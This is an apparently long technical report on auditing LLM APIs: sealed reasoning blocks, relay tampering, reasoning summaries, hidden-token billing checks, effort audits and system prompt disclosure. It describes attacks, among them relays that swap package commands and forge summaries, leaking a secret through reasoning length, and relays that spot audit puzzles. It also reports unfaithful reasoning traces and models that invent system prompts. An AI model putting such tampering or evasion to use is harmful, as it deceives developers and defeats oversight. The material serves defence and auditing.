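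The fourth row shows the attack that Luo and colleagues measured, which takes even less effort. The API finishes sealing a block before the model writes the command that follows it, so the block can't cover that command. The agent receives the malicious package name, runs the command and includes it in the history it sends with the next request. The next block is then tied to this altered history, so no inconsistency appears. The seal therefore doesn't protect against a swapped lodash command, but a provider's signature that the client could check would expose the swap.

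The prefix check is likely to catch bugs and clumsy edits by intermediaries, but a relay operator who has read the documentation can avoid it.

### Whether models notice edits to their own reasoning

Sealing matters less if a model can tell that someone has changed its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. These models accept reasoning in plain text, so the researchers could edit it freely.

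They used questions from graduate-level science, a broad set of academic subjects and a mathematics competition. Across the experiments they made six kinds of edit:

- inserting one irrelevant step
- removing one step
- deleting the second half of the reasoning
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole trace
- replacing the trace with another model's reasoning on the same problem

In the detection tests, researchers edited a random half of the traces and told the model that its reasoning might have been changed. Most results were only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and many were not statistically distinguishable from it. Even when half the reasoning was missing, most scores on the science and academic questions were no better than chance. The models did somewhat better on mathematics and on irrelevant steps. In early trials without the warning, they performed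 at chance.

The models did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests that they were detecting oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own style. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant step with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, accuracy fell well below 50%.

In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models how someone had edited the trace and asked them to find where. On the academic questions, the models located a paraphrased or missing step less than 10% of the time. They located an irrelevant inserted step far more often, from 42.5% of the time for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen.

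An attacker would have little reason to insert something irrelevant, so the edits that matter most are probably among the ones these models miss. In earlier informal tests cited by Napa and colleagues, however, models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or changed a decision, and many attacks would involve such edits. The leading commercial models may also be better at noticing edits, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because their APIs don't let outsiders supply edited reasoning. Training might help too. For now, it would be unwise to rely on a model to report that its reasoning has been edited, especially when an open-weight model's reasoning passes through a relay in plain text.

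### Whom the seal serves

The subtitle of Anthropic's help-centre article gives the check's purpose as "to protect against distillation". The company started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The check does little against a relay because Anthropic designed it to stop customers from misusing blocks, and a relay that falsifies the context consistently looks like an ordinary customer.

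Customers benefit in some ways. Tying reasoning to an account makes it harder for a stranger to exploit a leaked session log, and leaving earlier text unchanged preserves the discount for repeated input. The prefix check can also reveal bugs in the customer's own software. It would probably not have revealed Claude Code's bug in March, because clients may still leave out old reasoning as long as they don't remove a block between two they keep.

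Users can't inspect the contents of a sealed block. A developer can't check whether one contains a customer's address before posting a log, and Panfilov and colleagues found that some blocks contained personal information the user had never typed in that session. They warn against treating sealed blocks as confidential storage, because the model has to read the contents and might be prompted to reveal them.

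Panfilov and colleagues give arguments for and against encrypting reasoning. Encryption lets a model reason about dangerous information without revealing it to users. But if users could read the full traces, many more people could watch for bad reasoning than the few researchers who have access now. They suggest that providers consider disabling encryption for older models, whose reasoning is less valuable to competitors. This seems a reasonable compromise, though reasoning would stay encrypted for the most capable models, where oversight probably matters most.

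A saved block might still be useful if the developer and Anthropic disagreed about why the agent chose a package, because a court could order Anthropic to decrypt the developer's copy. The court would then have to trust Anthropic to report the contents honestly, or have an expert decrypt the block with the key. If one key still protects every customer's blocks, as Green inferred in May, giving the expert that key would put the reasoning in all other customers' blocks at risk.

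## What reasoning summaries and token counts can and cannot show

A developer who can't open a sealed reasoning block still gets the number of tokens the reasoning took and, if the provider offers one, a short summary. Both come from the provider, and the developer can't check either against the reasoning itself.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

On its newer models, Anthropic leaves the reasoning field empty unless the developer asks for a summary, mainly so that answers start sooner. OpenAI also sends a summary only on request, and customers may have to verify their organisation to get one for its latest models. Google offers summaries too, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025). All three companies charge for the full trace, even if the customer sees none of it.

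Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. It wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that a smaller model summarised only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and that developers could ask for the full text. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a session log in 2026 and finding a 600-character signature with no text beside it. McCanna reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time, the full trace was available only under an enterprise agreement. Anthropic now states that no display setting returns the full trace. This leaves open whether it is still available under a private agreement.

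Calling the summaries "not authentic" is a little harsh, since Anthropic discloses that they are summaries. But they are easy to mistake for the model's own thoughts because they can read that way. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and later includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. When the conversation continues, the user is therefore working from the summary while the model works from the reasoning trace.

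Some of Anthropic's models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what they found and what they will do next. With summaries switched on, the API summarizes these updates and returns them in the same kind of block as reasoning, so the client can't tell the two apart. A developer may therefore mistake a message to the user for private reasoning, and won't see that message in the model's own words.

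### What a summary leaves out

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare a reasoning summary with its full trace. Panfilov and colleagues found that the traces they recovered were more detailed than the summaries. Anthropic says that summarising preserves the key ideas, but no provider appears to have published an error rate for its summaries.

Suppose the developer has told the agent to use only packages the project already has. In a long trace, the model notes that lodash is not one of them and decides that the developer probably won't mind. A much shorter summary could accurately describe the diagnosis of the failing build but omit that decision, which is what the developer most needed to know.

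A reasoning summary is useful when it mentions a problem, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that there was no problem. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't solve this. Anthropic's API may refuse such a request on several models, and any reply would be a new text that, like the summary, the developer couldn't compare with the trace.

### What a trace leaves out

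Reading the full trace closes the first gap, but a second gap remains between the trace and the computation that produced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, about 39%. Both models are old by now, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The experiment still shows that a complete, unaltered trace can omit something that decided the answer.

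When a model uses a hint, its reasoning trace may not mention it, and even a perfect summary will then repeat the misleading account. If the trace does mention the hint, the summary may still leave it out. A developer who sees a tidy explanation therefore can't tell whether the reasoning was tidy or whether the trace or the summariser made it look that way.

### Rewriting a summary in transit

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documentation describes a way for a client to check that a summary is the one the provider sent. Anthropic's seal covers only the encrypted trace, and when a client returns a block whose summary was omitted, the server ignores any text in the readable field. Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering that, apart from the opaque fields, "you can mess with everything else", though he didn't mention the summary by name.

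A stricter check at the provider wouldn't help much. Even if Anthropic rejected any block whose summary had changed, a relay could rewrite the summary on its way to the developer and restore the original before forwarding the next request. Only a check on the developer's side can catch this, and it needs a signature that the developer can verify. AEX's signature would cover the summary, but sign-c's basic signature would not.

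Tampering with the reasoning summary matters most when a person approves an agent's commands. A relay that replaces lodash with a malicious package could also add a sentence to the summary explaining why the unfamiliar name is correct. The developer would then see a reason to approve the command that appears to come from the model. If the summary is switched off, the relay could invent one.

### Why providers hide traces, and who could still read them

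When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it gave a reason for hiding traces besides distillation and harmful content. It wanted to monitor the trace for bad intent, so it preferred not to train the model to make the trace comply with its policies. Such training might teach the model to write acceptable traces without changing how it behaves. But without that training, a trace may contain things that a company would not want to show customers.

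These reasons for keeping traces from the public are much weaker for a small number of auditors, who can sign contracts not to train models on what they read and can handle dangerous material securely. Traces also remain useful for monitoring when auditors read them, provided that the company doesn't respond to criticism by training the model to write cleaner ones.

An auditor with access to the traces could measure the first gap by sampling them and counting what their summaries omitted. It would be better if customers supplied the sample, because a provider could choose flattering examples. Customers already hold the sealed blocks and any summaries they requested, so they could submit both and have the provider decrypt the blocks for the auditor. The customer would have to consent, since a trace may repeat private data from the conversation. The auditor would also still depend on the provider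 to decrypt honestly. Access to the traces would not settle whether they reflect the underlying computation. For that, an auditor would need to run experiments on the model, such as the one with hints.

### A bill for 1,024 hidden tokens

OpenAI's guide includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The customer can count the other 162, about 14% of the total, but must rely on the provider's count for the rest.

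In Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity, an honest bill satisfies

c = π(τ),

where τ is the number of tokens that the service really consumed, π is the published price function and c is the charge. Suppose that output costs $10 per million tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, and that the provider overstates the hidden part by 30%.

| | Honest count | Overstated count |
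|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 162 tokens | 162 tokens |
| Hidden reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 1,331 tokens |
| Total output billed | 1,186 tokens | 1,493 tokens |
| Output cost of a million such requests | $11,860 | $14,930 |

The overcharge comes to $3,070, or 26%, and the answers are identical. Overcharges can be greater on larger jobs. Wang and colleagues cite a single benchmark run with OpenAI's o3 that cost $66,772, and calculate that overstating its hidden tokens by 30% would have meant an overcharge of more than $12,000.

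Some evidence suggests that the large providers don't overstate reasoning token counts. Panfilov and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 120 programming problems and found that, for most problems, the length of the recovered reasoning trace was close to the count reported by the API. They assumed the counts were right and used them to check the traces, so the comparison was not designed as a billing audit. Still, if a provider had consistently overstated its counts by 30%, the recovered traces should have been consistently shorter than reported. The comparison dates from July 2026, and customers can't repeat it because the providers have since blocked the method used to recover the traces.

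### Estimating length from the sealed block

A sealed block grows with the reasoning inside it, so its size gives a rough measure of the reasoning's length. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, a Claude Code user named Laurenzo found a correlation of 0.971 between block size and reasoning length in 7,146 cases where she had both the block and readable reasoning text. From block sizes, she estimated that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February 2026.

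Laurenzo could measure a drop this way but could not explain it. Claude Code also began hiding reasoning text, and an Anthropic engineer posting as bcherny replied that this affected only the display, not the reasoning. Anthropic later blamed three changes for lower quality, but the earliest came on March 4, after the drop Laurenzo had estimated. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason. In another case, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user who had requested high effort every time. On the turns where the model had made up facts, such as a list of packages, it had done no reasoning.

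If a model set to high effort reports zero reasoning tokens, the user has reason to check the answer. A high count is less informative, because a model can generate thousands of tokens repeating the same steps without making progress.

Block size might also help catch a relay that inflates the token count, because the block would look too small for the number of tokens billed. Nobody appears to have tested this. A relay could evade this check by sending the client a larger fake block and restoring the real one before the next request, and a provider could evade it by padding the trace before sealing it.

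The length of a model's reasoning can also reveal secrets. Green placed a secret in an application's instructions and forbade the model to reveal it. He then asked the model to do an easy calculation if a given bit of the secret was 0 and a hard one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the amount of reasoning differed. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit of one byte, the reasoning lengths differed clearly enough to indicate the bits, and response times gave a similar signal. An application that shows users exact reasoning token counts may therefore leak information its developers meant to keep hidden.

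### Committing to tokens without revealing them

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check a count of reasoning tokens without reading the whole trace. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text.

1. The provider splits the hidden trace into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. With an embedding model chosen by the auditor, it computes one embedding for each block and one for each token.
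2. For each token, it joins the token's embedding to that of its block. This is the token's fingerprint.
3. It hashes the fingerprints, builds a Merkle tree from them and gives the auditor the root.
4. If a customer questions the bill, the auditor picks some blocks at random and asks for the fingerprints of about a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider also sends the hashes that connect them to the root.

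If the provider claims 1,331 tokens but has put only 1,024 in the tree, some of the auditor's requests will be for tokens that don't exist. To avoid this, a dishonest provider can add 307 tokens of filler before building the tree. The hashes will then all be correct, so the auditor also needs to check whether any of the tokens are filler.

One small neural network estimates whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and another estimates whether the block is relevant to the final answer. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks, or about two of the six in the padded trace. If their scores are high enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the auditor adds more blocks, and a trace that still fails after all the blocks are checked counts as inflated. The customer can then ask the provider to justify the charge by showing the original text.

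CoIn's headline detection rate of 94.7% applies when there are three filler tokens for every real one. In the example, the customer would pay for 4,096 hidden tokens instead of 1,024. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected it 40.1% of the time. Even at three to one, detection fell to about 84% when the filler was copied from the same prompt, trace or answer.

Repeated audits would make up for some of this weakness, but honest traces can fail too. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. Sun and colleagues had a language model review blocks that the network had misjudged, and it also considered 36.7% of the genuine ones unrelated to the answer. At that rate, both would judge roughly 4% of all genuine blocks irrelevant. Real reasoning includes digressions, so an auditor would have to compare a provider's failure rate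 over many audits with the rate for honest traces.

CoIn needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to build the tree and compute the embeddings. It also reveals a little of what the provider wants to hide. With blocks of 256 tokens, an honest provider discloses about 38% of the block embeddings and fewer than 4% of the tokens. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct blocks from this material, they recovered the general meaning but not the wording.

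A dishonest provider can easily respond by making the filler relevant. It could have a cheap model write extra paragraphs on the same problem, or let the real model reason for longer than necessary. The tree does not prove that the advertised model wrote the tokens or that they were necessary for the answer. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on CoIn, concede in their later paper that cryptographic checks of this kind offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. Stronger proofs can cover the hidden computation, but they require far more computation.

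### Predicting the length of the reasoning

Wang and colleagues' alternative, PALACE, estimates how many reasoning tokens a question should have required and compares that estimate with the number billed, without examining the reasoning trace.

The auditor trains a small language model on examples that contain a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. After training, the model sees only a prompt and an answer and predicts the number of hidden tokens. Some subjects need much more reasoning than others, so the auditor trains a separate add-on for each, and a small classifier chooses which one to use. During this stage, a prediction ŷ earns the reward

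R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y),

where y is the true count. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is wrong by 100% or more scores 0.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four small models that Wang and colleagues trained. The last column compares predicted and true totals over a whole dataset, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total |
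|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 87% | 18% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Coding | 60% | 35% | 6% |
| Medicine | 59% | 34% | 14% |

On a single coding request, the method's usual error is larger than the 30% overstatement in the example, so the method can't detect it. Over a million requests, the error falls to about 6%, and the same overstatement would be detectable. A provider that inflated its counts by only 5% would probably go undetected and earn about $500 extra.

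Even the 6% figure depends on the customer's requests resembling the training examples. One of Wang and colleagues' simpler baselines, which used only the lengths of the prompt and answer, predicted single responses badly, but its totals were within about 2%, better than PALACE's. They attribute this to the baseline having learned the average for each dataset. A real customer's mix of tasks is unlikely to match those averages, and PALACE's totals may also be less accurate in practice.

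The customer can run an audit without the provider's help, but someone has to supply the training examples. For an open-weight model, the auditor can generate them. Wang and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. For a closed model, only the provider has the traces. A dishonest provider could release padded traces, or pick questions on which its model reasons for unusually long, and the auditor would learn to treat inflated counts as normal. Wang and colleagues require verifiable data that comes entirely from the provider's own models, but they don't explain how an outsider would verify it. The auditor would also need new examples whenever a new model or effort setting changed the usual reasoning length.

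### Comparing a service with itself

The effort audit by Zhang, Zhang and Liu, which found problems at six of seven relays, does not use token counts or response times, because a relay can alter the counts and delay its responses. On a relay that the researchers built, Gemini 3 Flash took 34.1 seconds at the effort level paid for and 7.6 seconds when the relay secretly lowered it. Adding a delay raised the second figure to 31.6 seconds.

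Comparing the relay's answers with those of the official API would cost money, and some customers have no access to that API. The audit therefore compares the relay's own answers to the same puzzle, requested once at high effort and once at low effort. If the relay secretly runs both requests at low effort, the two answers are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would make no statistical difference, so neither is more likely to be better.

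To decide when there is enough evidence, the auditor imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and always bets a fraction f of it on the high-effort answer. After d pairs with a clear winner, of which the high-effort answer won s, the gambler has

W(f) = (1 + f)^s × (1 − f)^(d − s).

The auditor averages this over all values of f from 0 to 1, and the relay passes if the average reaches 20. If the relay treats both requests alike, the game is fair, and the chance that the average ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Seven wins in a row are enough to pass, since they bring the average to about 32. One loss along the way raises the requirement to ten wins. The auditor can check the result after every pair and stop at any time, and the chance of passing a relay that treats both requests alike is still at most 5%.

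For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, three relays gave three different results:

| Relay | Score at high effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | Passed |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | Failed, too little reasoning |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | Failed, too much reasoning at low effort |

The auditor needs no outside reference to pass relay A. But to tell whether a failed relay gave too little reasoning or too much, the auditor has to compare the relay's scores with earlier scores from an honest connection. The auditor also needs an honest connection before the test, to find puzzles hard enough to distinguish the two settings.

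The audit requires nobody's cooperation, and a customer could run it against a provider as well as a relay. On the researchers' own relay, every honest service passed, and so did 3.7% of those that had lowered the effort. But that test covered only relays that reduced high effort to low. A relay could instead run high-effort requests at medium and low-effort requests with no reasoning. The high-effort answers would still beat the low-effort ones, so the relay would pass while saving money on both. A pass therefore shows only that the relay treated the expensive request better than the cheap one, although Zhang, Zhang and Liu interpret it as proof that the relay delivered the effort the customer paid for.

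Test puzzles are also easy to recognise. Many ask for a winning move in Nim, a game played with heaps of stones, or for a calculation with very large numbers. The auditor changes the numbers each time so that the relay can't store the answers, but a relay could still detect this kind of puzzle and give it full effort. Some routers already wait for particular conditions before injecting malicious code, and detecting a test puzzle would be no harder than that.

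An audit costs less than $0.20 for 13 of the 20 models on which it works. It doesn't work on seven other models, including some of the most capable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, high and low effort gave the same result in 29 of 30 pairs. GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest version of every type of puzzle even at low effort. Claude Fable 5.2 showed a difference only on a counting problem that cost about $1.30 per pair, so a full audit would probably cost more than $10.

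These models reason for as long as a problem needs, even at low effort. Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that a customer whose relay lowers the effort setting loses little, at least on tasks that a program can grade. The loss may be greater in writing, analysis or software design, where no scoring method is yet consistent enough to run the test.

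## Published system prompts and notices of model changes

A company can change how a chatbot behaves by adding one sentence to its system prompt, and few companies let outsiders read these prompts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors. Some companies publish their prompts, and some APIs report when a request went to a different model or lost part of its context. These disclosures are the companies' own accounts of what they did, and outsiders can only partly check them.

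### The Grok incidents of 2025

In February 2025, the system prompt for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to Newsday (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Willison's blog post *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes Babuschkin as saying that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

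At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response.

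xAI took nearly two days to explain. It said that an employee had got around its code review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised new checks on its staff, a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It did not release the unauthorised wording. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the same change had also led Grok to question the Holocaust's death toll on May 15, a connection that The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) considered possible.

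Publishing the prompts failed as a remedy within two months. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed an update containing "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. xAI also quoted a prompt instruction that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found no such sentence in xAI's published prompt history. The company was updating the GitHub files by hand, and he suggested that it publish each prompt automatically on deployment. Another blogger, Gruber (2025), pointed out that xAI's main argument for being trusted after May had been that it published its prompts.

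The GitHub files apparently showed the prompt that xAI meant to use, while old code added something else. Even a complete prompt would have left some of Grok's behaviour unexplained. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. In July, Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although no published instruction required this. xAI added a line to the prompt against this and, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), said that a fix to the model itself was coming.

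Publishing the prompts still helped, because Willison needed a public history to search in order to show that a sentence was missing. xAI's later corrections also appeared in that history as dated changes. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed the collection a year after xAI created it.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, when ITPro reported that experts had broadly welcomed the move. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, reproduces that model's prompt. Anthropic also keeps earlier versions online, so outsiders can see what changed. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section on copyright. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers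 were suing Anthropic.

The published text is only part of the model's input. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison noticed that the new prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations. When he asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model still described detailed rules for it and attributed them to a separate block of text, one of several that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on.

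Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code. One of those prompts contained the April 16 instruction that made the agent perform slightly worse, so developers who followed every published change would have missed the instruction.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to publish the prompts of their consumer chatbots. In May 2025, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* listed xAI and Anthropic among the few major companies that did. Volunteers were still gathering leaked prompts for ChatGPT and Gemini in 2026, in collections such as *System Prompts Leaks*, which suggests that OpenAI and Google had not published them. There is less evidence about Meta. OpenAI does publish a long document on how its models should behave and dated notes on changes to ChatGPT. But the August 25 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), for example, covers new features such as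 shared scheduled tasks, not the wording of the model's instructions.

### API fields that report changes

Developers who use an API write their own system prompts, so they mostly need to know which model answered and whether it received everything they sent. Several response fields provide relevant information.

| Field | What it reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The model that the provider says produced the answer | Whether that model really ran |
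| OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" | A code for the configuration behind the API | What changed when the code changes |
| Anthropic's "input_transformations" | Reasoning blocks that the API dropped, or let through despite a mismatch | Blocks that a relay removed earlier |
| Anthropic's "diagnostics" | The first difference between two successive requests | Alterations present in both requests |

OpenAI introduced its fingerprint code in 2023 for developers who wanted repeatable outputs and needed to know when something behind the API had changed. Developers have reason to rerun their tests when the code changes, but an unchanged code is weaker evidence that the system is the same, because OpenAI alone decides what the code covers.

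The diagnostics field gives more detail. According to Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics*, the client opts in with its first request, and the API stores hashes and estimated token counts under the response's identifier. When the client includes that identifier in its next request, the API compares the two requests and reports whether the earliest difference is in the model, the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages.

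Suppose the developer's coding agent connects through a relay that starts adding hidden instructions to the system prompt at the third request. The API reports "system_changed". If the relay adds the same instructions to every request from the start, the API finds no difference. If the relay changes only the reasoning setting, the API returns "unavailable", which can also mean that the conversation was too long to compare. And the relay can delete the field from the response.

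Anthropic built this feature to help customers keep the discount for repeated input, and it does that well. It works only on Anthropic's own API, where it would have pointed LiteLLM's customers to the moved system messages. Unlike the prefix check on sealed reasoning, it covers all Claude models and never blocks a request. But the stored hashes expire after a short time, so it is no use in a later dispute.

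### Switching to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model. It had announced the plan earlier that month, but many people who had chosen GPT-4o complained that the switch happened without notice. The head of ChatGPT replied that the routing applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users therefore had to suspect a switch and ask about it, then trust ChatGPT's own answer.

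In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with limits that users could not see. It disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a document on the model's safety and abilities, that it would make Fable less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The methods included rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity) and small amounts of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

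No check on the response would have revealed these limits. The answer would still have carried the name Fable 5, and a provider's signature on it would have been valid. Random sampling would have been little better. A sample of 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of including any that the limits affected, and the tester would still have had to recognise a weakened answer.

Researchers objected loudly, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy a day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. The company said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while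 a hidden one can be narrower and stop fewer innocent requests. That is a real advantage, but hidden limits hurt every customer who gets a poor answer and can't tell whether the model was unable to do better.

When a safety filter stops a request to a Fable model, the Claude apps usually pass the request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and some frontier AI development as triggers. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. According to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no switch.

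The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An outsider who plants suspicious text in a source file might therefore be able to switch a developer's agent to a weaker model, although the notice would still appear.

The API works differently. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a stopped request returns a refusal unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. With a fallback, the response names the model that answered, a marker shows where one model took over from the other, and a usage record lists every attempt. Developers can still misread this in two ways:

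- If the filter stops a streamed answer partway through, the start of the stream has already named the original model. A client that logs only that first name will attribute the whole answer to the wrong model.
- For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the conversation may go directly to the fallback model. These responses carry no takeover marker, because no model refused, so the client has to read the model name and the usage record.

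After a switch, according to Anthropic, none of the permitted fallback models can read the sealed blocks containing the refusing model's earlier reasoning, but the original model can read them again if the conversation returns to it. An unnoticed switch would spoil the results of model tests. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each answer.

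If the requested model is overloaded, Anthropic's API returns an error instead of using the fallback. A router, however, may send the request to another model and rewrite the model name in the response. The agent in the failing build would then see the requested name, whichever model wrote the command.

### Testing whether the published prompt is in use

A published prompt is often a template. xAI's files contain placeholders, and Anthropic's prompt has one for the current date and time. Before the model runs, software fills these in and adds tool descriptions, feature instructions and perhaps facts about the user. So the published file can be accurate and still differ from the text the model reads. A company could also give some users a different prompt.

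Asking a model for its system prompt sometimes works, but models can make one up. Green, writing in Cryptography Engineering, found that neither Claude nor OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a system prompt when a developer uses them through the API without supplying one. Both still claimed to have one, and invented plausible text when he pressed them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting prompts from all 41 models it tested, but it scores most of them by how closely a model's answers agree with one another, so a model that kept inventing the same plausible prompt would also score well.

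Refusals are no easier to interpret. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt, the model declined, then confirmed that its instructions forbade sharing the prompt. Willison first took this as a sign that xAI was becoming less open. He then added that a display error might have hidden the text, and that in another case the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

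An answer is more convincing if it contains a distinctive detail that the tester can confirm elsewhere. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, he got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. A model without that example in its context would be very unlikely to choose a skateboarding axolotl, so this part of the published prompt was almost certainly in use, though the test can't rule out other text in the context.

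A tester can look for additions to the published prompt by giving the model that prompt through the API, asking the same questions there and in the company's app, and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The May change to Grok was crude enough that a single dog photo aroused suspicion, but subtler changes take far more work to detect. If the model recommends a certain product in 10% of answers under the published prompt and 20% in the app, the tester needs about 200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 10% against 11%, the tester needs nearly 15,000 from each. The tester also has to guess which subject to ask about, and any difference might have a harmless cause, such as web search or an unpublished feature block.

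Checking token counts is an easier way to look for hidden instructions, which add tokens to the input. A tester sends a request of known length and compares the reported input count with the official one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, used token counts as an independent sign that third-party API providers had added system prompts. A small surplus may be harmless formatting, but a surplus of several thousand tokens, such as Wu and colleagues found at some relays, points to hidden instructions or false billing. A relay can hide its instructions from this check by subtracting their tokens from the reported count and absorbing the cost.

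Hidden prompts can also make an honest provider look as if it has switched models. Many tests of model identity compare a service's wording with that of a reference copy, and an added prompt changes the wording. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing the models themselves, two such tests wrongly reported a different model 67% and 53% of the time. The AgentProv test instead uses the model's choice of tool when several would do equally well, such as calendar tools with different names. It repeats each of 20 such choices 50 times, and its false alarm rate was 7%.

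If the wording test fails but the tool test passes, a hidden prompt is a more likely explanation than a substituted model. Combining the tests is less helpful if the hidden prompt specifies which tools to prefer, as a wrapper's prompt easily might.

### Binding a provider to a secret prompt

Companies have some good reasons to keep system prompts secret. A prompt may contain safety rules that attackers could learn to avoid, and *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) notes that it may also contain know-how that competitors would like to copy. But secrecy also hides instructions that users would object to. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products. Nearly all the products had at least one instruction that protected users, but about 40% also had at least one that worked against users. One prompt told the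 model never to say it was an AI. Another told the model to include the user's personal information in answers without explaining that it had access to it.

Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors confidentially review prompts before deployment and certify the ones that pass. But a company could have one prompt certified and then run a different one.

A commitment would make that riskier. For each version of the prompt, the provider computes

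c = H(salt ‖ prompt)

and publishes c in a log before using the prompt. It also includes c in every signed response. The auditor receives the prompt and the salt in confidence and confirms that they produce c. Users learn nothing about the text, but they can see when it changes, and two users can compare their values to find out whether the provider claims to be giving them the same prompt. If a court later obtains the prompt and the salt, it can check them against the value that a customer saved.

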